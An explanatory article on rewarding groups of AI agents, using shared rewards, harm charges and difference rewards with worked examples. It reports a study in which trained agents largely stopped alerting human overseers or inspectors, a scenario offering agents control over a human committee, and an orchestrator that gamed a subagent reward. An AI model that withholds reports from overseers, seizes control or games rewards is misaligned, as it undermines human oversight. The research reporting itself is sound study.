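# Shared utility or individual rewards with penalties for harm: designing incentives for groups of AI agents

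## The design problem and a worked example

Incentive design for groups of AI agents means choosing what each agent is rewarded for. An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a program that steers a warehouse robot and a language model that writes and tests software on its own. When several agents work in the same place, they draw on the same machines, time or customers, and an agent that does well by its own measure can leave the group worse off. Whoever trains or deploys the agents can deal with this in two main ways. They can reward every agent for the whole group's result, or reward each agent for its own results minus a penalty for the harm it does to the others.

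The theory comes partly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, and partly from economics and game theory.

### Agents, rewards and the joint utility

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation, and it learns by gradually changing the policy to increase its total reward over time. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate these terms with a game in which robots collect items on a grid, some of which take more than one robot to collect. The designer could give every robot +1 whenever any of them collects an item, or reward only the robots that took part. Under the second scheme, a robot does better by reaching an item before the others,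 though it still needs their help with items that one robot can't collect alone.

Rewarding every agent for every item is a shared reward. All the agents receive the same number, the joint utility G, which scores the outcome for the whole group. Rewarding an item only to the agents that collect it is an individual reward, which the designer computes separately for each agent, usually from that agent's own results.

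The choice between shared and individual rewards changes an agent's best strategy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents that gather resources and lose a little reward with every step. If they share a reward, their best plan is to divide the field between them and finish quickly. With individual rewards, an agent can sometimes do better by first taking the resources near the other agent, even though the whole job then takes longer.

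Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, strictly separate the group's score, G, from the agents' own payoffs. The designer's problem is to find payoffs that will produce a high G if each agent pursues only its own. They compare this to a national economy, which an observer may score by its gross domestic product while the people in it look after their careers and bank accounts. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the problem similarly for groups of language-model agents, saying that rewards are misaligned when an agent can raise its own reward without raising the welfare of the group.

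### Choosing the rules

Mechanism design is the part of economics that deals with this kind of problem. It starts from a desired outcome and asks which rules would lead participants there if each of them acted in its own interest. *Mechanism design theory*, a Nobel Prize page on the 2007 economics award, includes social welfare, profit, a fair allocation and a sound environment among the possible objectives, so the theory leaves the designer to decide what G should count.

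Roughgarden, in *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory*, introduces the field with a badly designed tournament, the women's badminton at the 2012 Olympics. Teams played first in groups and then in a knockout stage, and a team's place in its group determined whom it would meet and when. After an upset in another group, a much-feared Chinese pair entered the knockout stage as a runner-up. Two teams that had already qualified, one Chinese and one South Korean, then had to play each other for first place in their group. The winner would probably face the feared pair in the semifinal, where defeat meant bronze at best. The loser could not meet that pair before the final, with silver already certain. Both teams tried to lose, and officials disqualified them. Roughgarden holds the tournament's designer responsible for failing to anticipate this, rather than the players, who were pursuing the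 best medal they could get. The same reasoning applies to an agent that earns a high reward in a way its designer dislikes, because the agent did what it was rewarded for doing.

Game theorists predict what a set of rules will produce by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in that limited sense, but it may still be a poor outcome for every agent.

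### Three agents on one server

Suppose three agents share a server. Agent i submits x_i jobs, and the total across all agents is X. Jobs are divisible, so x_i can be 2.5. The server slows down as it fills up, and each job is worth 12 − X to the agent that submitted it. Each job is worth 8 when there are 4 jobs on the server and 2 when there are 10. Past 12, congestion makes every job a net loss. The joint utility is the total value of the jobs, G = X(12 − X).

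Let each agent first earn the value of its own jobs and nothing else. If the other two submit t jobs between them, an agent that submits x earns

x(12 − t − x).

The slope of this expression (its derivative with respect to x) is 12 − t − 2x, and the agent's earnings peak where the slope is zero. Since X = t + x, this condition can be written as x = 12 − X. The value of 12 − X is the same for all three agents, so all three must submit the same amount. Then X = 3x, the condition becomes x = 12 − 3x, and x = 3. The server carries 9 jobs worth 3 each, every agent earns 9, and G is 27. An agent that submitted 2 or 4 jobs while the others stayed at 3 would earn 8, so none of them has a reason to change.

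Suppose somebody could set the total number of jobs directly. The slope of X(12 − X) is 12 − 2X, which is zero at X = 6. Six jobs worth 6 each make 36, the highest total value the server can yield. If the jobs are split equally, each agent submits 2 and earns 12. The self-interested agents submit 50% more jobs than this optimum and lose a quarter of the attainable value.

They lose it because each extra job lowers the value of everyone else's jobs by 1, and the agent that submits it bears none of that loss. If each agent has submitted 2 jobs and one adds a third, its own earnings rise from 12 to 15, while the other two agents' earnings drop from 12 to 10 each. The agent gains 3, the others lose 4 in total, and G falls from 36 to 35. The loss of 4 is an externality, an effect of one agent's action on others that its own reward does not reflect. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General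 Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) gives pollution, overfishing and traffic as the classic cases, and traces the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource they depend on, to the same cause.

The temptation remains even when the other agents give in to it. If each agent could choose only between 2 and 3 jobs, its earnings would be as follows.

| The other two agents submit | Earnings from 2 jobs | Earnings from 3 jobs |
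|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 and 3 | 8 | 9 |

An agent earns more with three jobs in every row, yet if all three agents choose three jobs, each gets 9 when it could have had 12. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off when they all make it. The simulations in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) have the same structure. Their agents draw on common resources, and the reward functions favour short-term individual gain.

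When agents may submit any number of jobs, their incentive to deviate from a joint plan is stronger than the table suggests. Hao and colleagues measure this incentive by the deviation gain, the most that an agent can add to its reward by deviating alone. If the plan is 2 jobs each, an agent does best by submitting 4, which raises its reward from 12 to 16, so the deviation gain is 4. If the plan is 3 jobs each, the deviation gain is zero.

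The numbers are rescaled from a bandwidth-sharing game in *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of university slides. In that game, n players share a network's capacity, and in equilibrium each takes 1/(n + 1) of it. Larger groups do worse. Ten agents on the server would submit about 1.1 jobs each and keep only a third of the 36. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which language-model agents behaved similarly and flooded a shared job queue.

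### The two designs on the server

With a shared reward, the designer gives every agent all of G, regardless of how much its own jobs brought in. At 2 jobs each, all three agents receive 36. If one agent adds a third job, every agent's reward falls to 35. That agent loses 1 by adding the job, whereas it gained 3 when it was rewarded only for its own jobs.

In the other design, the agent keeps the value of its own jobs and is charged for the harm they do. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou. The third job still brings in 3, but it harms the other two agents by 4, so the charge is 4 and the agent again ends up 1 worse off. Tumer and Agogino view rules against insider trading similarly. A trade that used to enrich the trader at the economy's expense may now lead to prosecution, which brings the trader's interest closer to everyone else's.

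For this one step, both designs turn a private gain of 3 into a loss of 1, which equals the change in G. The designer needs only the total value on the server to calculate the shared reward, but setting the charge requires knowing what the other agents would have earned if this one had held back. The server records only what they did earn. In the example, the designer can calculate the missing amount from the formula 12 − X. Real systems seldom come with a formula, so the designer would have to estimate that amount to set the general charge, which must cover every action and not just the step from 2 jobs to 3.

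### One designer or several owners

All of this assumes that someone can set whatever rewards seem useful. That is reasonable when one company trains or instructs all three agents. The agents have no goals except the ones the company gives them, the company can measure how congestion affects its own jobs, and a reward of 36 given to each agent is only a number in a training program. Teams under a single designer already exist. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents on a shared codebase at Anthropic. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

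The problem changes if the three agents belong to three companies that rent the server from a fourth. The server's operator cannot rewrite the agents' rewards. It can set a price per job, limit the queue or turn jobs away, and each company's agent will respond according to the goals it already has. Any charge is now real money, and a customer can avoid paying it by taking its jobs elsewhere. The operator also doesn't know what a job is worth to each customer. It could ask, but a customer has good reason to exaggerate if it expects a better place in the queue. Mechanism design developed around this second situation, and Ng and colleagues describe its task as combining the private information and preferences of many agents into one decision that serves them all.

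Tumer and Agogino also distinguish a designer who writes the agents' payoffs from one who must add incentives to goals the agents already have. They think it doesn't matter whether an agent's old payoff plus an incentive is called a new payoff, since the sum is the same. The arithmetic is correct, but the designer must know the old payoff to work out the right incentive, and when the agents have several owners, someone else has that knowledge.

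A company can also be in both positions at once. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish training all the agents in a system from training one agent among others that the trainer does not control, and many arrangements fall in between. Suppose one company owns two of the agents on the server and a competitor owns the third. The company gives its two agents a shared reward that counts only their own jobs. Each agent now takes account of the congestion it causes the other, and together they cut back from 6 jobs to 4. The competitor's best response is to increase from 3 jobs to 4. Total value rises from 27 to 32, but the company's share falls from 18 to 16, while the competitor's rises from 9 to 16.

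## Paying every agent the joint utility

With a shared reward, each agent's reward is the joint utility G. If one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward changes by exactly as much as G does. A change that increases the agent's reward therefore helps the group, and a change that harms the group reduces the agent's reward by the full amount of the harm.

It follows that every best joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium. When G is as high as it can be, no agent can raise it by changing its own action, so no agent can raise its own reward that way. With individual rewards, an agent may gain by deviating from the best joint outcome, as in the server example, where the gain is 4.

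### Best choices on the server

If the other two agents submit t jobs between them and an agent submits x, all three now receive

(t + x)(12 − t − x).

The slope with respect to x is 12 − 2(t + x), which is zero when t + x = 6. The agent's best choice is therefore 6 − t, where t is the number of jobs the others submit, or zero if the others already have 6 or more on the server. When the others submit 4, it submits 2. With an individual reward its best choice was 6 − t/2, so it would submit 4. For every job the others add, an agent with a shared reward withdraws one of its own, which keeps the total at 6, while an agent with an individual reward withdraws only half a job.

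A combination of jobs is an equilibrium exactly when it adds up to 6. If the total is above 6, an agent with jobs on the server gains by removing some, and if it is below 6, any agent gains by adding some. Every equilibrium therefore yields the maximum joint utility of 36.

Some of these equilibria divide the jobs unevenly. Suppose the agents start with 3 jobs each and adjust one at a time. The others already have 6 jobs between them, so the first agent to move cuts its own to zero. Its reward and G both rise from 27 to 36, and no agent changes its number of jobs after that. This is harmless if a single company owns all the jobs. A designer who wants an even division has to write that preference into G, because the shared reward does not otherwise depend on whose jobs the server runs.

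### When the agents settle on the wrong plan

The server case is easier than one where the agents' choices have to match, because one agent's jobs can replace another's. Suppose two agents exchange data and each must choose format A or format B. Each receives 10 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B. If the formats differ, the exchange fails and each receives 0.

The best outcome is for both agents to choose A, and this is an equilibrium, as guaranteed. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to A alone would cut the shared reward from 6 to 0. The agents can stay at 6 even though they have the same goal, since the guarantee only covers changes by one agent and both must switch to reach the best outcome. The worst equilibrium yields 60% of the best outcome, a ratio game theorists call the price of anarchy.

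Learning can lead both agents to settle on B when both would get more from A. If the other agent chooses A with probability p, the average reward is 10p for choosing A and 6(1 − p) for choosing B, so A is better only when p exceeds 3/8. Suppose format B is easier to produce, and untrained agents use it 70% of the time. The average reward is then 3 for A and 4.2 for B. Both agents learn to use B more often, which further lowers the average reward for choosing A. They end up with a reward of 6, even though each agent was improving its reward at every step.

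### A copy of G or a share of it

Instead of giving each agent all of G, a designer could divide G among the agents, as partners in a firm divide its income. This changes the agents' incentives when they bear private losses. For example, suppose an effort causes an agent a private loss of 4 and raises G by 10. With a full copy of G, the agent gains 10 and loses 4, so the effort is worth making. With a third of G, it gains 3.33 and still loses 4, so it does better to skip the effort and collect a third of whatever the others produce, which economists call free-riding.

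If the agents on the server have no private costs, dividing G doesn't change their behavior, because a third of X(12 − X) peaks at the same 6 jobs as the whole. But suppose each job costs its agent 3 to prepare. An agent with a full copy of G adds jobs until 12 − 2X, the amount one more job adds to G, has fallen to 3. That happens at a total of 4.5 jobs, which also leaves the most value after everyone's preparation costs are subtracted, 20.25. An agent with a third of G stops when a third of 12 − 2X has fallen to 3. That happens at a total of 1.5 jobs, which leaves only 11.25 after costs.

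Dividing the payment differently wouldn't solve this in general. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied teams in which nobody can observe an individual's effort and pay can depend only on the team's total output. He proved that if the payments always add up to exactly that output, no rule for dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

For example, if three agents each make an effort that costs 4 and adds 10 to the output, the output is 30, or 18 after costs. If one of them shirks, the output drops to 20. Shirking saves an agent 4, so its pay must fall by at least 4 to deter it. But no one can tell from the output who shirked, so every agent's pay must fall by at least 4, or 12 in total. Payments that add up to the output can't fall by that much, because the output fell by only 10.

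With an effort cost of 3, the required fall would be 9, and an equal split would work. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that effort varies smoothly. Border's (2004) lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, fill in Holmstrom's proof, beginning with the case in which pay also varies smoothly with output. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs an agent exactly as much as it adds to output. For the agent to choose that level, its pay must rise by the full amount it adds, so each agent's share of any extra output must be 1. Since the shares must sum to 1, this is possible only in a team of one. Border then extends the proof to rules under which pay jumps, using the argument given above for the three agents.

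The solution is to let some of the output leave the team. In Border's version, each agent receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the small case, the bonus could be 9. If all three agents work, each keeps 5 after its costs, and 3 of the 30 is left over. An agent that shirks gets nothing. Holmstrom has a principal from outside the team run a scheme that doesn't balance the budget, and suggests that this gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships. But the bonus brings back the problem with the two formats. If the other two agents are idle, one agent's effort raises the output only to 10, which earns no bonus, so all three staying idle is also an equilibrium.

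A designer who owns all the agents can avoid this difficulty because the rewards are not money. If G rises by 10, the designer can credit 10 to each of three agents without having to get the other 20 from anywhere. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) write in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that such a designer has the agents' entire "psychology" to work with. Holmstrom's theorem applies when the rewards are payments to separate owners out of a common income.

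### Too little information in the reward

Papers on reinforcement learning also use "free-riding" for a different problem, in which an agent learns to do nothing useful because it can't tell from G whether its own action helped. This can happen even when the agent receives all of G as its reward and loses nothing by contributing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers train teams of language-model agents, uses the term "credit diffusion" for what happens when every agent receives the same credit.

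Suppose the three agents on the server submit 3 jobs each, and then one cuts back to 2 while another tries 5. The first agent's change alone would have raised G from 27 to 32. But the server now carries 10 jobs, so G is 20 and the first agent's reward falls by 7. Over many trials, the effects of the other agents' experiments average out and the agent can learn that cutting back helps, but the number of trials needed grows with the size of the team.

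The two problems need different remedies. An agent that receives a third of G but bears the full burden of its effort will shirk, and will do so more reliably as it learns. A larger share would make it stop shirking. An agent that can't detect its own effect in G already has the right incentive, but it needs more data or a reward that isolates its contribution.

Researchers have not settled on one way to reward groups of agents. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 10 use a shared reward, 4 an individual reward and 15 a hybrid. Zhang chose these works for their relevance and warns against treating the counts as a survey of the whole field.

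### Training only the coordinator

One way to avoid credit diffusion is to let only one agent learn. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task into parts and starts subagents to work on them in parallel. The developers train only the orchestrator and keep the subagents frozen. They give two reasons, unstable training and ambiguous credit. Credit is ambiguous because a shared reward can reward a subagent's mistakes when the final answer is correct and punish its good work when the answer is wrong.

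When the subagents are frozen, their output is part of the orchestrator's environment. The orchestrator is then the only learner rewarded for the task's result, so there is no need to divide credit between it and its subagents. But the subagents can't learn from the joint result how to be better teammates.

The orchestrator still needed help to reach a good policy. Its reward is

λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf,

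where r_perf scores the result of the task. The first term pays for starting subagents. Its purpose is to prevent what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything alone. This resembles the pair of agents stuck on format B, since an orchestrator that has never learned to delegate well gains little by trying it once. Paying for subagents invites a new abuse, in which the orchestrator starts many of them without a sensible division of the work, so the second term pays for subtasks that the subagents complete. The developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, and by the end only the result counts.

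### Avalon-M1

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained every agent on the shared reward, as they describe in *Avalon-M1*, a November report from the company General Reasoning. Their model has 120 billion parameters and can work alone or as an organisation. In an organisation, one agent acts as chief executive (CEO), hires up to eight specialists and assigns them roles such as data engineer. All the agents run on the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read another's complete record of work.

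After each run, the training program adds up the rewards that all the agents collected, much as the server's G adds up the value of everyone's jobs. The program runs each task 16 times and subtracts the average total from each run's total. The difference, once scaled, is the run's advantage. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that any agent wrote in that run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When an organisation of nine agents does well, training therefore also reinforces any specialist that contributed nothing.

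Training adds two penalties and a time limit to this rule. One penalty applies to tokens in turns with faulty tool calls. The other applies to an organisation that hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, which discourages the model from working alone, much as the subagent reward does in *Kimi K2.5*. The time limit rises from 2 hours to just over 5 during training. A shared reward alone gives no reason to prefer fast parallel work to slow work by one agent if the result is the same, but with a deadline, agents working in parallel can earn more reward before time runs out.

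The model trained for 200 steps on 147 sets of tasks. Its average score on 16 benchmarks, taken over single agents and organisations of different sizes, rose from 46.3% to 51.8% with this training. Zarov and colleagues also compared the trained model working alone with the same model working in a team, which shows what the organisation contributes. An organisation with up to eight specialists beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by 3.6 points on average across all 16, though the results varied greatly with the kind of task.

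| Benchmark | Single agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software repair) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
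| KellyBench (return on a betting stake) | −4.4% | −11.5% | −13.6% | −22.8% |

Organisations did best on work that is easy to divide. They didn't help on the three coding benchmarks, where the parts of a task tend to depend on one another. The ProgramBench score rose only slightly, from 30.6% to 31.2%. The drop on the software repair benchmark was only two of 51 tasks, but on Terminal-Bench the full organisation solved six fewer of 89. On KellyBench, which is not one of the 16 benchmarks, every added specialist budget increased the losses.

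Much of the gain comes from the amount of text the agents produce. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as many tokens as the full organisation before submitting an answer, the agent recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage. Eight independent attempts, with the same model choosing the best, reached a similar average. The organisation's clearer benefit was speed. It took about a third as long as the long-thinking single agent and a little over half as long as the independent attempts.

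The model appears to have learned to use a team during training. Two other models, placed in the same kind of organisation without this training, did worse than they did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, although unfamiliar tools may explain part of that. Specialists planned or offered help to a teammate in about 10% of team runs early in training and in almost 60% near the end. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%. One would expect these changes under a shared reward, because an agent earns as much from a teammate's progress as from its own.

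The study shows that a shared reward can train nine agents together without any estimate of individual contributions, which resolves the worry in *Kimi K2.5* for teams of this size. Individual credit might still help, since Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with it. They also lacked the computing power to train a single-agent version on the same tasks for the same cost.

Zarov and colleagues also leave open whether the method alone would work for organisations of hundreds of agents or more. To get a usable signal, they needed large batches, which grew from 200 groups of 16 runs per training step to 900 groups, or 14,400 runs. Their setup makes the signal noisier because episodes can run to millions of tokens that all receive the same credit, several agents share each result, and each batch covers many kinds of task.

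### How the trained agents behave in other settings

A shared reward aligns the agents with one another during training, but the same model may later meet partners whose interests differ from its own. Zarov and colleagues tested this by saving versions of the model at different points in training and placing them in games and scenarios for which the model had not been explicitly trained.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. A player does best by free-riding, keeping its own money while the others contribute. The agents' average contribution peaked at 81% at training step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to between 50% and 53% in the last versions. The agents always began generously, but from step 150 on, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of the games, compared with 23% at step 100. When the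 game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

The stag hunt is closer to the problem of the two formats. Eight agents each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if at least six of them join in, and catching a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens. Everyone does better with the stag if enough of the others choose it. During training, the share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds out of three fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their reasoning, the agents focused on the guaranteed payoff and the risk that too few others would join, and after a failed round they tended to conclude that six hunters were unlikely next time. They did not talk more about self-interest as training went on. Later versions reasoned at greater length but coordinated less.

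In another game with two rival teams, each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them against the other team or put them into a pool for all eight players. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% around steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10% and 12%. Agents mostly kept the freed tokens or gave them to their own teams. The pool for everyone never received more than 1%, so the agents became less hostile without showing concern for both teams together.

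Not all the tests went this way. In a fishing game, the agents kept their requests close to the sustainable quota at every stage, and the stock never collapsed. In another scenario, two of a crew of eight had to leave so that the air would last for the rest, and enough agents left in time in every run up to step 190. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, but most of the agents chosen declined to go, nobody volunteered in their place, and the run ended in disaster. Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the agents' cooperation more conditional. The agents kept cooperating where the rules enforced it or where it brought a benefit within the episode, but cooperated less where it depended on trust.

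The remaining tests concerned people outside the organisation. A shared reward makes each agent bear the full effect of its actions on G, but not the effects that G leaves out. Anyone whose welfare G does not count is an outsider. A team may learn to cooperate perfectly without becoming more considerate of outsiders or more open with its overseers.

Zarov and colleagues used three scenarios in which the agents could report a problem to humans. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did in 300 runs. At step 50, agents reported concerns to an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 onward they either reported to the inspector or petitioned the committee in at most 7% of runs. In the second scenario, other agents pressed the tested agents to join a collective cyberattack on a company that hosts AI models. The tested agents refused, but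 the share of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to between 0% and 3% from step 150 onward.

In the third scenario, engineers were under pressure to sign a falsified safety report, and at least 99% refused at every stage. The share that also informed the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, returned to 68% at step 190 and ended at 53%. The overall change was not statistically significant. Reporting thus fell lastingly in two of the three scenarios, while agents continued to refuse to do harm in all three.

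The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, even though the agents had almost stopped sending alerts long before then. The figure fell to 70% at step 200. Zarov and colleagues suggest that external reporting declined because no reward in training ever depended on it. But they had no comparison model trained on individual rewards, so the decline could equally come from the choice of tasks or from reinforcement learning in general. They plan to train further models with a reward for external reporting.

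## Charging each agent for the harm it causes

A Pigouvian charge subtracts from an agent's individual reward the harm it causes to others. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compared an investment's private net product, which is what the investor gets, with its social net product, which also includes gains and losses to other people. In the earlier example of a third job on the server, the private net product is 3 and the social net product is −1.

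One of Pigou's examples is a tenant farmer whose lease is about to end. The farmer takes as much out of the land as possible, and the yield stays low for years afterwards at the landlord's expense. Leases reduce this problem by making tenants pay for damage they leave behind, but Pigou thought it would disappear completely only if the person who invests in the land also owns it. Charging an agent for harm is like making the tenant pay for damage, while a shared reward is like ownership because it gives each agent a full stake in what happens to the others.

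### A price per job

Suppose the designer charges c for each job. An agent that submits x jobs while the others submit t now receives

x(12 − t − x) − cx.

The slope with respect to x is 12 − t − 2x − c, which is zero when x = 12 − c − X. All three agents again submit the same amount, so X = 3x and x = 3 − c/4. A charge of 4 reduces each agent's submission from 3 jobs to 2 and raises G from 27 to its maximum of 36.

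| Charge per job | Jobs per agent | Total jobs | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 33.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 33.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small errors in the charge hardly reduce G. At a charge of 5, G is still about 35.4. But the loss grows with the square of the error, whether the charge is too high or too low. At a charge of 8, each agent takes only one job and G is 27, the same as with no charge.

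The right charge is 4, the harm that an extra job does at the best outcome, where the other two agents have 4 jobs between them. If the designer instead measured the harm when each agent has 3 jobs, the other two would have 6 jobs between them and the charge would be 6. That charge is too high, and the agents would submit only 4.5 jobs in total.

G does not include the charges. With 2 jobs each, every agent earns 12, is charged 8 and keeps 4, but the server still produces a value of 36.

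According to Ng and colleagues, an authority needs enough information to price the harm fairly accurately and the power to make agents pay such a charge. The main alternative is a cap-and-trade system, in which the authority issues a fixed number of permits and lets the agents trade them. On the server, the designer could issue 6 permits, but would then need to know the best total number of jobs instead of the best price.

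An agent can learn to respond to such incentives by trial and error. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a simulated agent moving along a line of squares, which can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that lowers its own reward but reduces the accumulated pollution. When the agent learned only from its own rewards, the result was inefficient. With a simple subsidy, it took the detour more often early in each run, and less pollution accumulated. Subsidising the clean action makes it more attractive relative to the dirty one, as charging for the dirty one would.

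### The difference reward

A flat price of 4 is exact only when the other agents have 4 jobs on the server. In general, an agent's x jobs lower the value of each of the others' t jobs by x, so the total harm is xt. An agent that pays for exactly this harm receives

x(12 − t − x) − xt.

The same number comes out of a calculation that never mentions harm. The difference reward of agent i is

D_i = G − G_−i,

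where G_−i is what the joint utility would have been without agent i. On the server, this is

(t + x)(12 − t − x) − t(12 − t) = x(12 − t − x) − xt,

which is the agent's own payoff minus the harm to the others. The two calculations agree whenever G is the sum of the agents' payoffs. Taking an agent out of G removes its own payoff and restores whatever the others lost because of it. Clarke payments, which mechanism designers use in auctions, charge each participant for harm to the others on the same principle.

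At 2 jobs each, an agent earns 12 and causes 8 in harm, so its difference reward is 4. This equals the agent's effect on the group's total, which is 36 with it and would be 32 without it (4 jobs worth 8 each). At 3 jobs each, an agent earns 9 and causes 18 in harm, so its difference reward is −9. The group's total is 27 with the agent and would be 36 without it.

Charging each agent for the harm it causes doesn't require separate payoffs. If a team of coding agents gets one score for a finished program, nobody can say how much of it each agent earned, but the designer can still ask what the score would have been without a given agent.

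### Why both designs lead to the same choices

Hold the other agents' actions fixed and compare two actions, a and b, that agent i could take. Then

D_i(a) − D_i(b) = [G(a) − G_−i] − [G(b) − G_−i] = G(a) − G(b).

Agent i's choice cannot affect G_−i, so subtracting it leaves the agent ranking its actions exactly as it would with a shared reward. On the server, the difference reward peaks where 12 − 2t − 2x = 0, so the agent's best choice is x = 6 − t, the same as when it receives all of G.

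If each agent's best choices are the same as under a shared reward, so are the Nash equilibria. These always include the best joint outcome, but the bad equilibria remain too. Suppose two agents both use format B, the worse format. If either disappeared, no exchange would take place and G would be zero, so each agent's difference reward is the full 6. Switching to format A alone would reduce that reward to zero, so charging for harm gives neither agent a reason to switch.

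With a flat price of 4 per job, an agent's best choice is 4 − t/2, and the only equilibrium on this server is an even split of 2 jobs each. The exact charge allows any division of the 6 jobs, including one in which a single agent submits them all. But when agents are not at the equilibrium, the flat price can give them the wrong incentive. If the others already have 6 jobs on the server, an agent paying 4 per job adds one more and lowers G from 36 to 35.

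Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove a corresponding result for agents that learn by policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probability of an output according to the reward that followed it. The designer can subtract any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output without changing the average update, so the subtraction can improve on the shared reward only by making the updates less noisy.

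Ben-Gal and Tong also calculate what goes wrong without the charge. Suppose two language-model agents each answer a question, and a program called a router uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time and the second's 20%. The agent whose answer is used earns 1 if the answer is correct, and the other agent earns nothing. If both answers are correct, the first agent earns 0.8 on average, although the system would do just as well without it. The second agent would have earned that 0.8 if the first had not displaced it. They prove that, for training generally, the error in the selected agent's incentive equals the reward it takes from its competitors.

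The cancellation fails if an agent can influence the term that the designer subtracts. Suppose only two agents use the server. Agent 1 submits its jobs first, and agent 2 then brings the total up to 6. Each of agent 1's jobs is worth 1 less than each of agent 2's, so G is highest, at 36, when agent 1 submits nothing. To compute agent 1's difference reward, the designer subtracts from G the value it would have with agent 1's jobs deleted and agent 2's left as submitted. If agent 1 submits nothing, its reward is zero. If it submits 6 jobs, agent 2 submits none, so the designer subtracts zero and agent 1 receives all of G, which is 30. Agent 1 takes over the server because its reward includes credit for work it prevented agent 2 from doing.

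Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by resetting everything that the agent's action affects, which they call its effect set. In the example, the effect set includes agent 2's jobs. With both agents' jobs set to zero, the subtracted term is always zero, so agent 1 receives G and leaves the server to agent 2. The designer does not have to work out what would really have happened, because the reset state need not be one that could ever occur, as long as G can be calculated for it. A designer who wants to know what agent 2 would have done instead has to estimate it.

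### Factored and learnable rewards

The equivalence also runs in the other direction. Let z and z′ be any two joint outcomes that differ only in agent i's action, and let g_i be agent i's reward. Wolpert and Tumer call the system factored if, for every agent,

sgn[g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] = sgn[G(z) − G(z′)],

where sgn gives the sign of a number, which may be positive, negative or zero. In a factored system, an agent's action raises its own reward exactly when it raises G. They prove that this is the case if and only if every agent's reward has the form

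g_i = Φ_i(z_−i, G),

where z_−i stands for the other agents' actions and Φ_i is a function that increases with G.

A reward of this form satisfies the condition. For the converse, suppose the other agents' actions are fixed and two of agent i's actions lead to the same G. The right side of the condition is then zero, so the left side must also be zero, and both actions must earn the same reward. Agent i's action can therefore affect its reward only through G, and the reward must rise when G does.

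Shared rewards and difference rewards both have this form. For a shared reward, Φ_i equals G, and for a difference reward, it equals G minus a term that depends only on the other agents. By the theorem, if an individual reward with a charge never misleads an agent about what helps the group, it must be a rescaled or shifted version of G.

The flat price of 4 is not factored, yet its equilibrium is the best outcome. A designer therefore doesn't need factored rewards if the agents are sure to reach equilibrium. Factored rewards matter while the agents are still learning, because they give the agents the right incentives before equilibrium is reached.

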